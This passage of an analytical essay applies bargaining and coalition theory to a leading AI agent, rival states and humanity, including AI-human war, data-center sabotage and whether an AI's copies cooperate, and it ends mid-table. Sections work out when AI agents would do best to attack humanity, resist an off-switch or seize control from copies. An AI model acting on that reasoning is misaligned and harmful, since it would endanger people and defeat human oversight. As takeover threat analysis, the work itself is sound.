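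This war can start without either side making a mistake. Fearon stresses that the two sides can agree about the odds and understand each other's motives perfectly. R fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to attack it later. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

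### When a growing lead provokes an attack

R attacks in the example because its chance of winning falls so far in one step. If it fell only to 0.6, R could expect 0.55 from a later war, and peace would be worth up to 1.55. R would break even if its chance fell to 0.4.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides save by not fighting. If the prizes continue forever, the shift happens once, and both sides care enough about the future, R will attack whenever

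Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in R's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prizes that a war destroys. If R's chance is about to fall by 0.4, it will attack unless a war would destroy at least 29% of everything at stake.

R's present chance of winning doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose A is well ahead, and R's chance of winning will soon fall from 30% to 5%. R will probably lose if it attacks, but it will still attack if the war would destroy less than 20% of the prizes. Once R's chance is down to 2%, it has little left to lose by waiting, and it will attack only if war would destroy less than about 2% of them. So A is in the most danger while its lead is growing but not yet overwhelming.

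If a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make a rival attack. This may be why nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with one another. The same reasoning suggests that a rival will look for a less destructive way to stop the leader, such as sabotage.

A might respond by striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.05, no peaceful division is stable when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.1. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly that attacking first was an advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July.

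Concealing the lead creates another problem. If R underestimates A, it may demand more than A will concede, and the two may fight as a result. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Russia therefore refused to compromise. Japan couldn't correct Russia's overconfidence, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims and revealing Japan's war plans would have spoiled them.

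### War between AI and humanity

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies this theory to AI, with humans as the declining side. Humans can expect AI systems to become much more powerful, so they can't trust a bargain struck today. The paper considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. The theory wouldn't apply to far stronger systems, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

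Goldstein expects AI to gain power in ways that make bargaining unusually hard. Developers have a financial incentive to keep training larger models, which tend to be more capable. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. The two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually, but a sudden jump gives the declining side no time to gain allies or strengthen itself.

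Some bargains would themselves shift power. If humans agree to let an AI system improve itself a little, it will be stronger in the next negotiation and can ask for more. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans may not be able to guarantee that they won't use the switch to impose new terms. Goldstein compares these cases to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights in 1967, in which whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

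*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If humans shut down an AI that would have cooperated, the AI gets nothing and humans lose the benefits it would have provided. The paper notes that the AI's incentive to fight could rise if it expects humans to attack. Humans who know this have more reason to attack early.

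Such a war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their own, and that their data centers may be in human cities. But if this makes a war more destructive, it also gives both sides more reason to avoid one.

Goldstein's argument assumes that AI systems can act together, or that one system is powerful enough to fight alone. It also treats humanity as one side, though some states might prefer to ally with the AI. Still, A is in much the same position as the AI in Goldstein's argument. If humans own the hardware A runs on and can switch it off, they may have a better chance of stopping A now than they ever will again.

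### Sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that built a superintelligent system might be able to dictate terms to the others if it controlled the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way.

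Rivals could start by spying on the leading developer, then covertly corrupt its training data or damage its models. If that failed, they could openly attack the computers that run a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort they could bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think states' AI projects are already vulnerable to such attacks, because attacking a data center is much easier than protecting one. Above-ground sites can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and an underground site might take three to five times as long to build. During construction, rivals could sabotage it or threaten something else its owner values.

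Under MAIM, a country avoids racing for dominance because it expects its project to fail, much as a country under mutual assured destruction avoids attacking because it expects retaliation. If every state understood this, there might be a long standoff in which none tried to build superintelligence alone.

A few months earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before anyone completes it. A state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. In the last case, the leader's advantage would be too small to rely on.

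How likely is such sabotage? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims about the United States and China, with the United States ahead:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
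| If both are true, the US backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true. But the attacks would hurt the leader whether or not it backed down, and there is a 42% chance that the first two claims are both true. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so a six-month delay would erase most of that lead.

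These probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney gives several reasons for doubt. China might fear retaliation, or expect to copy American advances soon enough to avoid being dominated. The US could also expand its projects in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that eliminating a rival's AI program might not be feasible.

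### What if rivals can't see who is ahead?

MAIM works only if states can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they probably can't. States can see chips and data centers but not better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less money and hardware than its leading American competitors. The important work may also be spread across many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.

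States could therefore make two kinds of mistake. American officials might see China buying advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and sabotage a harmless project, or they might miss a new design that put China far ahead. Closer spying would reduce these errors, but the same spies could steal technology, so the country being watched might treat even defensive spying as an attempt to get ahead.

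AI Frontiers warns that uncertainty could push both sides toward attacking early. A state that waits for better evidence may wait too long, and its rival knows it has this worry. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, however, Patell and Guest (2026) expect uncertainty to make peace easier in some cases. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other countries. If so, the leader does not have to reassure it as much.

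The example of A and R shows how both could be right. Suppose R isn't sure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.7. If A gives R the whole of the first prize, waiting is worth 1.25 to R if its chance falls and 1.65 if it doesn't. R will attack only if it thinks a fall is more than 75% likely. So if A is about to pull away, R's doubts may protect A. But if A isn't about to pull away, those doubts can only put A at risk, because R would never attack if it knew the truth.

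Doubt protects A less if A won't make large concessions. If A gives R only 0.9 of the first prize, R will attack when it thinks a fall is more than 50% likely.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that would also apply to A. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a much more powerful country. And a leading country that is sincere now may change its aims once it has the power to dominate.

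Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't do much to reassure rivals. A leader that plans to attack later has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war now than a peaceful leader does, so it will spend just as much and then attack anyway. A public promise works better in principle, because breaking it would damage the leader's reputation, but other countries may not be able to punish a leader that no longer needs them.

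A leader could instead give valuable property to a third party and forfeit it if the leader attacked. In the example, A gains 0.15 by offering R the minimum instead of the promised 0.4. If A would forfeit property worth more than 0.15 by doing this, it would keep its promise, and R would have no reason to attack in the first period. But a larger prize requires more valuable property. If AI made the second prize 100 times larger, A would gain 15 by breaking its promise, which is fifteen times the whole first prize.

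Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips for this purpose. The US could keep some of its chips in a country it doesn't control and continue using them remotely. If the US attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The US might try to recapture them by force, but it would then have to attack two places at once. Patell and Guest consider this kind of arrangement promising but far outside normal policy.

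Another approach is to make an attack impossible. Developers might remove dangerous abilities from their AI systems, or build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would then have to verify that these limits worked and that the developers had no secret systems without them. They would also need to know that a restricted AI wouldn't help design an unrestricted successor, or invent a technology with military uses.

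A rival has less reason to attack if its chance of winning falls slowly, so Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. He also proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans, which would give both sides more to lose from war.

A could also give R real power before the shift, for example by sharing enough technology to keep R's later chance of winning above 0.4. R could then expect more than 0.35 in the second period without trusting A. This avoids the war but shrinks A's lead. If A can't make binding promises, it may have to give up some of the advantage it planned to rely on.

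Patell and Guest note that an adversary might expect to catch up eventually, in which case a commitment has to hold only until it does. A temporary lead may therefore be easier to keep peacefully than a permanent one.

### Planning against rivals that adapt

A leader could avoid some attacks by predicting what would provoke them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* gives a reason to doubt that an AI agent would do this well. Developers often train and test AI systems in settings that don't react to them. In the standard mathematical model, fixed rules determine what follows each action. But after a system's release, people, institutions and other AI systems notice what it does and change their behavior. The system may then do much worse than its test results suggested.

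AI booking agents might learn to reserve restaurant tables that nobody intends to use, so that their customers always have a choice. Restaurants would respond by overbooking, and the strategy would stop working. This problem may be worse for more capable systems, because the more they exploit a pattern, the more reason others have to change it.

The paper argues that intelligence may not be enough for an agent to predict how others will adapt, because there is no past data on how the world responds to an agent more capable than any before it. Other agents may also change their plans because they know it is predicting them, and the number of possible combinations of responses quickly becomes unmanageable.

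These are reasons to expect errors, but they don't prove that a capable agent must make them. The paper is about ordinary uses of AI, not war, and developers could train an agent against opponents that adapt. But better prediction wouldn't remove the commitment problem, since A and R go to war in the example even though they predict each other perfectly.

If A predicts poorly, it could underestimate its risk of being displaced and end up in a worse position. Suppose nobody has attacked A in ten years, and A concludes that the risk is low. For most of that time, R may have expected to remain strong and so had no reason to attack. Those ten years are weak evidence about what R will do when its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3.

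## Can weaker agents combine against the strongest?

A may be safe from each of the other agents separately and still lose to several of them together. The philosopher Hobbes thought every human being is in this position. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

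Hobbes based this on the claim that people are nearly equal. One person may be stronger or quicker than another, but he thought the differences were small overall. An AI agent might be much further ahead of its rivals, so Hobbes's conclusion may not hold for A.

Hobbes also saw that if a group joins forces to seize someone's farm, whoever ends up with the farm can expect another group to try to take it. Agents thinking of combining against A therefore have to consider what their allies will do once A is gone.

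### Which coalitions hold together?

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In the simplest version of their model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest for good. The remaining agents divide everything in proportion to their power, so each wants to belong to the weakest group that can win and last. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners can turn on each other.

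A *self-enforcing coalition* is a winning group in which no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. A subgroup would be willing only if it were self-enforcing too, since otherwise some of its own members would be expelled next.

Suppose agents A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them have more than half of the total of 12, enough to expel the third. But if B and C expelled A, C would have more than half of the remaining 9 and could then expel B. B foresees this and refuses to join C. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so no agent is expelled.

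If an agent with a power of 8 joins, the total rises to 20. The original three hold 12 of that, so they can expel the newcomer. They also know that they won't split up afterward.

The 8 could try to prevent this by proposing an alliance with the 4 and the 5 against the 3. This alliance would be stable, because the 8 would have less than half of the alliance's total power of 17. But the 5 would get only 29% of everything, compared with 42% in an alliance with the 3 and the 4, and the 4 would get 24% instead of 33%. Every other alliance the 8 could propose is either unstable or worse for its partners, so the others expel the 8.

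The result depends on how strong the fourth agent is:

| Power of the fourth agent | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The 2, 3 and 4 expel the 5 |
| 8 | The 3, 4 and 5 expel the 8 |
| 11 | The 3, 4 and 5 expel the 11 |
| 13 | The 13 expels everyone else |

Raising the fourth agent's power from 8 to 11 doesn't help it, but raising it from 11 to 13 gives it everything. The agent would even be safer with a power of 2 than with 8 or 11, because the others would then expel the agent with a power of 5 instead.

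These results assume that every agent knows exactly how powerful they all are. In practice, an agent with a power of 11 might believe it has 13, and act as if nobody could remove it. The model also assumes that allies can add their powers together. If the agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 coordinate so badly that their combined power is only 10, they can't expel the agent with 11.

### The danger of setting a precedent

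In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson raises a similar problem using the example of 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of these people could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group ever outgrow the rest.

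Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest that this fear might not prevent a coalition. They show that when agents are nearly equal, a group is self-enforcing only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63 members, and so on, where each size is twice the previous one plus one. A group of 7 is stable because any smaller majority within it would have 4, 5 or 6 members, and groups of those sizes would break up.

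By this rule, a bloc of 51 is unstable, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20 and then stay together. If the 100 people understood this, 63 of them could form a bloc, exclude the other 37 and have no reason to split again. But that bloc would be fragile, because if one member dropped out, the strongest 31 of the remaining 62 could expel the rest.

Davidson gives four reasons why people might form a bloc despite the precedent:

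| Reason | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Some people accept the danger, as coup plotters do when they make a later coup against themselves more likely |
| Ideology | The members share a belief, such as support for democracy, and don't expect a smaller group to unite around one that excludes the others |
| Commitment | AI might let the members bind themselves not to split again |
| Government | If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away |

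Davidson finds the arguments from ideology and government the most convincing. The argument from government favors A if A can control its own parts, because a single agent doesn't have to worry about allies. A's opponents can take less reassurance from the argument from ideology, because if only fear of A unites them, they lose their reason to stay together once they win.

### Why has nobody combined against the United States?

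Political scientists call it *balancing* when states act to resist a rival that threatens to become too powerful. *Grand Strategy* (2024), from the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces, from external balancing, in which states form alliances.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that if one state became too strong, others might arm themselves and join forces against it. *The Security Curve and International Politics* infers from this that more power makes a state safer up to a point, but less safe beyond it. The agent with a power of 8 is past that point.

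The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only superpower. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), most scholars in the 1990s thought this wouldn't last, and Waltz expected other great powers to challenge the United States soon. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant state was durable and peaceful.

In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) gave several reasons why other states would not balance against the United States. China, Russia, Japan and Germany were the most able to do so, but any of them that built up its forces would alarm its neighbors long before it threatened America. Oceans made the United States harder to attack and less threatening to other states. Several major powers were also its allies and benefited from its position.

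America's opponents also had to coordinate. One government controlled American power, but they would have had to build a lasting alliance "while America was watching". Brooks and Wohlforth point out that coalitions have several times stopped a state from becoming dominant, but have never overthrown one that already was.

This last point is weaker evidence than it seems. Brooks and Wohlforth also say that no state in the modern system had ever been as dominant as the United States was in 2002. If so, no earlier coalition had a chance to overthrow such a state. The history does suggest that a leader faces the most danger while it is still rising, as in Powell's account of preventive war.

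According to a review by Stuenkel (2015), Brooks and Wohlforth later argued that the usual constraints on the leading state mostly stop working once it passes a threshold. The threshold in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is half of all power, but it isn't obvious how to measure a country's power. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) compares the United States with China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain in 2006. The United States accounted for 66% of the seven countries' military spending but only 46% of their economic output.

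By military spending, the United States was like the agent with a power of 13, which nobody could remove. By economic output, it was more like the agent with a power of 11. The other six could have afforded to outspend it if they had worked together for long enough, but they didn't try. Brooks and Wohlforth noted in 2002 that most major powers' military budgets had been shrinking relative to their economies since 1995. The "strategic partnership" between China and Russia had never led either of them to take a serious risk against the United States.

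Other scholars think it is too early to draw a conclusion. *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* calls the case for an American exception weak and says that no new great power has begun serious balancing, "at least, not yet". Ikenberry and colleagues expect American dominance to end eventually. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, accepts that the United States has become less dominant over the past 20 years, but finds that other countries are still doing little to balance against it.

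Only some of this would protect an AI agent. A would have the advantage of being a single decision-maker facing many, but it wouldn't have an ocean between it and its rivals, which might even run in the same data centers. The states that could have balanced against America also had a good deal to lose by doing so, since they traded with it and relied on it for defense. If A cheats agents like B whenever it can, those agents have less to lose by joining a coalition against it.

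### Can a coalition keep secrets from the leader?

Kokotajlo gave another reason for doubt in his exchange with Christiano. To stop a leading AI project from pulling further ahead, a coalition must keep its discoveries from the leader. Otherwise the leader can use the coalition's ideas as well as its own secret ones.

Kokotajlo thinks a large coalition would find it very hard to keep secrets from the leader, because some of its many people will leak or sell what they know. The coalition could try to cut the leader off with a worldwide embargo, but if it had enough political power to enforce one, it could shut the leader down instead. Without that power, it would have to restrict its secrets to a few people, such as the heads of the member companies.

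The more members a coalition needs to overpower the leader, the harder it is to hide a plan to attack. Suppose the leader has a power of 8 and every other agent has a power of 1. A coalition needs at least nine members to be stronger than the leader. If each member independently has a 5% chance of leaking the plan, the probability that nobody leaks it is 0.95^9, or about 63%. If the leader has a power of 50, the coalition needs at least 51 members and the probability falls to about 7%.

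Christiano didn't see why the coalition would need to be so secretive. Companies already keep their methods private while selling the results to each other, and a leader that sells nothing misses out on that income. On this view, the world economy already works as a coalition against any project that hoards its discoveries, one that nobody has to organize and that a leak wouldn't end.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest together, but they seldom join forces. He expected AI projects to form two or three alliances of nearly equal strength. A would then have allies of its own and would have to worry about losing them.

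Secrecy matters most when A can act on what it learns. States can form a defensive alliance openly if the strongest state has no way to stop them. But if A could disable its weaker rivals one at a time, they would have to hide their plans until they were strong enough to resist.

### Is there time to form a defense?

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether AI development will end with one superintelligent agent or several. In their basic model, the first powerful agent tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Three lengths of time decide the outcome. The lag time is how far the second agent is behind the first, the attack time is how long the first agent needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and the defense time is how long the second agent needs to protect itself. The first agent prevails if

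attack time < lag time + defense time

For example, suppose A needs 10 days for an attack, while B is 6 days behind and needs 5 days to protect itself. B will be ready on day 11, one day too late, so it loses even though it can build a defense in half the time A needs for an attack.

In this model, the outcome depends on the lag between the two agents. The time they take to become powerful is the same for both, so it cancels out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defenses that take days, and defenses about twice as fast as attacks. With the probabilities they assign to this person's beliefs, the chance that one agent prevails is at least 92%.

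Those probabilities are illustrative, but a lag of months fits the measured leads between AI developers. If A were seven months ahead, B could survive only if A needed more than seven months to prepare an attack.

The basic model has only two agents, so no coalition can form. It also assumes that they can't bargain, that they interact only once, and that any completed defense works perfectly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions later in the paper, including the limit to two agents.

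An alliance helps weaker agents only if it saves more time than it takes to form. In the example above, suppose a third agent, C, is also 6 days behind, and that B and C can protect themselves in 3 days instead of 5 by dividing the work. They will be ready on day 9 and both survive. But if they first spend 2 days agreeing on terms, they won't be ready until day 11, no sooner than if each had worked alone.

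Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with several superintelligent agents than with one. If each agent has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably won't share them, but about a tenth of a large group will. Humans might also have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. The main danger is that the agents might fight for a long time and kill people in the process.

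### When mutual threat leads to early fights

A strong agent that fears a coalition might attack before one can form. Hobbes thought that without a common authority, the most reasonable way to be safe was "anticipation", which meant mastering other people until nobody left was strong enough to be a danger. But everyone else can reason the same way.

Consider a world with many AI agents whose goals conflict completely, so that only one of them can get what it wants. To succeed, an agent must first defeat humanity and then defeat the other agents. Suppose each agent has an equal chance of winning the final fight. Then A's overall chance is

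chance of defeating humanity / number of agents

Suppose A is the only such agent today, and has a 1% chance of defeating humanity if it acts now. If each year that chance doubles and the number of agents grows by half, A should wait. After about six and a half years, it would be certain to defeat humanity, but there would be about 15 agents, so its overall chance would be about 7%. That chance would fall from then on, so A would attack at that point.

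Now suppose the number of agents doubles every year, while A's chance of defeating humanity grows by only 50% a year. A's overall chance would fall to 0.75% after one year and keep falling. A would therefore do best to attack at once, even though it would almost certainly fail. In this model, agents that improve slowly are the most likely to attack early.

The agents might do better by working together until they were strong enough to defeat humanity. But each of them would then have to trust the others not to strike first. Suppose two agents have these chances of eventually winning, in percent, with A's chance given first:

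| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. A does better by attacking in both cases, and so does B, so both attack and get 20. Each gets 30 points less than if both had waited, because striking first has a one-point advantage. If a surprise attack were worth 49 instead of 51, neither agent would want to attack while the other was waiting.

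Agents like these couldn't keep an alliance together for long. A slow-growing agent would want to destroy the faster ones before they got too far ahead. Another might earn humans' trust by exposing its allies' plans.

This doesn't make A safe, because a short alliance might be enough to end its lead, even if the members went back to fighting each other afterward. If one agent came close to winning, all the others would urgently need to stop it, and they might even help humans do it.

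An agent that is about to lose everything is also less deterred by what its allies might do later. In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the agent with power 4 is safe if it does nothing, so it refuses to help expel the agent with power 3. But if A were about to become strong enough to expel everyone, doing nothing would no longer be safe. The agent with power 4 would then do better to join a coalition that might betray it than to face A alone and certainly be expelled.

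All of this assumes that the agents' goals conflict completely. Agents that can trade, or that would be satisfied with part of the world's resources, have more to gain from peace and less reason to attack at 1% odds.

### Who benefits from binding promises?

The members of a coalition also face a commitment problem, since they can't credibly promise to share the winnings fairly once the strongest agent is gone. Hobbes wrote that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and thought that people keep promises only when they fear the consequences of breaking them.

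AI agents might be better than people at combining against a stronger rival. They could inspect each other's code before making an agreement. They might even build a joint agent to act for all of them, with goals that give each member a share in proportion to its bargaining power. But an AI agent's goals may not be written anywhere in a form others can read, and an agent could show its partners code that it isn't running.

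Binding promises wouldn't always help weaker agents. In the example with powers 3, 4 and 5, if the strongest agent could bind itself never to expel the middle one, the middle agent would have no reason to refuse an alliance against the weakest. The two would expel the weakest agent, and the middle agent's share would rise from 33% to 44%.

Binding promises can also save the strongest agent. Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 8. The 8 and the 3 together have 11, more than half the total. Without binding promises, the 3 would never join the 8, because the 8 could expel it once the others were gone. If the 8 can bind itself, the 3 gets 27% of everything by joining it, compared with 25% in the coalition against it, so the two would join and expel the 4 and the 5.

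The agents with power 4 and 5 might respond by promising the agent with power 3 more than its proportional share, and the agent with power 8 could then raise its own offer. If A has less than half of all power, the result may depend on which side makes the more believable offer. If A has more than half, or if it hears about the weaker agents' talks and can attack before they finish, no offer among them can save them.

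## Can an agent count on its own copies and subordinates?

A single agent has some advantages over a coalition, since it has no allies to pay or keep secrets from. But A needs help to guard its data centers, run factories and watch its rivals, and its helpers will control some of the machines its lead depends on. A could copy itself or delegate the work to other systems.

### When is a copy an ally?

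A is no more capable than an exact copy of itself. If A makes nine copies and divides its hardware equally among all ten, the original has a tenth of the total power. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' rule about nearly equal agents, seven of the ten could expel the other three, possibly including the original, and then stay together.

Whether the copies would want to do this depends on their goals. Suppose A and its copy both want malaria to be eradicated. If they share the hardware, they have an 80% chance of succeeding. A fight would destroy some of it and cut the chance to 70%, whoever won. Both therefore prefer to share, and neither cares which of them runs the project.

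Now suppose A's goal is "that I keep control of this data center". Philosophers call this goal *indexical* because what it refers to depends on who has it. In the copy, "I" refers to the copy, so the two can't both get what they want. If full control is worth 1 to each, shared control 0.5 and no control 0, and a surprise attack has a 90% chance of winning full control, then attacking is worth 0.9, which is more than sharing, so agents with indexical goals can be enemies even if their code is identical.

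Even copies that both want to eradicate malaria might fight if they stopped trusting each other. Suppose one copy, A, would certainly win if it struck first, and that sharing hardware with a copy whose goals had changed would cut the chance of eradicating malaria to 30%. A should strike once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other copy's goals have changed.

### Should copies cooperate because they think alike?

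Copies that each want control for themselves may still have a reason to cooperate. Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A's points come first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by defecting, whatever the copy does. The same is true for the copy, so under the usual analysis, both will defect and get 1 point each.

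The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed, and called his alternative *superrationality*. He argued that two identical reasoners facing the same problem will reach the same answer. They will get 2 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they don't, so both should cooperate. In the previous section, two agents attacked each other because striking first was worth 51 points and waiting was worth 50. Exact copies that reasoned as Hofstadter suggests would expect 50 points each if they waited and 20 each if they attacked, so they would wait.

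This argument is controversial because A's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. According to *causal decision theory*, A should consider only what its choice causes, so it should defect. According to *evidential decision theory*, A should also treat its choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it should cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling the agent as part of the world it predicts. Such an agent can use its own plans to predict what similar agents will do, which can justify cooperating with a copy.

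How similar do the players have to be? Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, let b be the probability that the other player will change its choice in the same way if A changes its own. Suppose both players are planning to defect. If A switches to cooperating, it can expect 2b points instead of 1, so it should switch if b is more than one half. In this game, cooperating costs A 1 point and gives the copy 2. More generally, A should cooperate if

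b × benefit to the other player > cost to A

If the benefit were 10 points instead of 2, a b of just over 10% would be enough.

The threshold depends on what the copy does when it doesn't follow A. The calculation above assumes that it defects. If A instead expects it to do the opposite of A in those cases, the threshold rises, and A should cooperate only if the probability of a match is above 75%.

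### How copies grow apart

Two AI agents based on language models are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Kundu and colleagues note that this is rare in practice. A's copies would also stop being exact as soon as they started work, because one would remember guarding a data center and another would remember negotiating with B.

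Two copies with different memories may still reason alike about most problems and make the same choices. Different tasks are a bigger problem, because Kundu and colleagues' theory covers only symmetric games, in which the players face the same choice. If the copy controls A's power supply but A doesn't control the copy's, the copy has to decide whether to switch A off, and A has no matching decision. The copy therefore learns very little about its own safety from the fact that A thinks as it does.

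Further training can change how an agent reasons about cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports such differences between providers and between model generations. If A trains one copy to negotiate and another to find flaws in software, it can't assume they'll still make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What language models do when they meet their own kind

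Kundu and colleagues told nine language models to score as many points as they could in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also told each model how similar its reasoning was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, because it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score.

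The models' written explanations suggest that those that cooperated did so for selfish reasons, since they often mentioned their own points and seldom the total for both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of the explanations contained superrational reasoning. This is the kind of cooperation A would need from copies with indexical goals, but it is fragile, since models from different developers responded in opposite ways to the same information. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, and A might have thousands of copies.

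The models were also poor judges of similarity. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, recognized that the score was meaningless. When the models rated similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often disagreed. A copy that judges similarity this poorly might trust an agent that resembles it only on the surface.

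In other experiments, researchers told models directly that they were facing themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round game. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, a player who contributed a point got only 0.8 back, and the other player also got 0.8.

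In the first two studies, each model really faced a different one. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The instructions told the players either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. They also told each player to put the common good first, to put its own score first, or neither. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed in the first study when it believed that it was playing itself:

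| Model | Both told to be selfish | Both told to serve the common good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 | +2.6 | −2.8 |

Selfish models gave more to a supposed copy of themselves, and public-spirited ones gave less. But these effects mostly shrank to less than a point in the second study, when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for explanations and no longer reminded the models every round who they were playing.

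In the third study, four real copies of the same model played together in 50 games for each set of instructions, and only some groups were told that they were copies. Telling Sonnet 4 raised its contributions by up to nearly 2.5 points when it was instructed to serve the common good, but made no significant difference when it was instructed to be selfish. Under selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told, while Llama 4 stopped contributing sooner. None of the changes for GPT-4o were significant. An agent would need to know which of these models it most resembled before relying on its copies to cooperate.

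In larger groups, an agent's label can matter more than what the agent is. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into games where they had to agree on a leader or which members to exclude. No agent gained by favoring its own family. The experimenters measured how closely the groups of agents that followed each other's votes matched the family labels, on a scale from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

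| What the agents saw | Choosing a leader | Excluding members |
|---|---|---|
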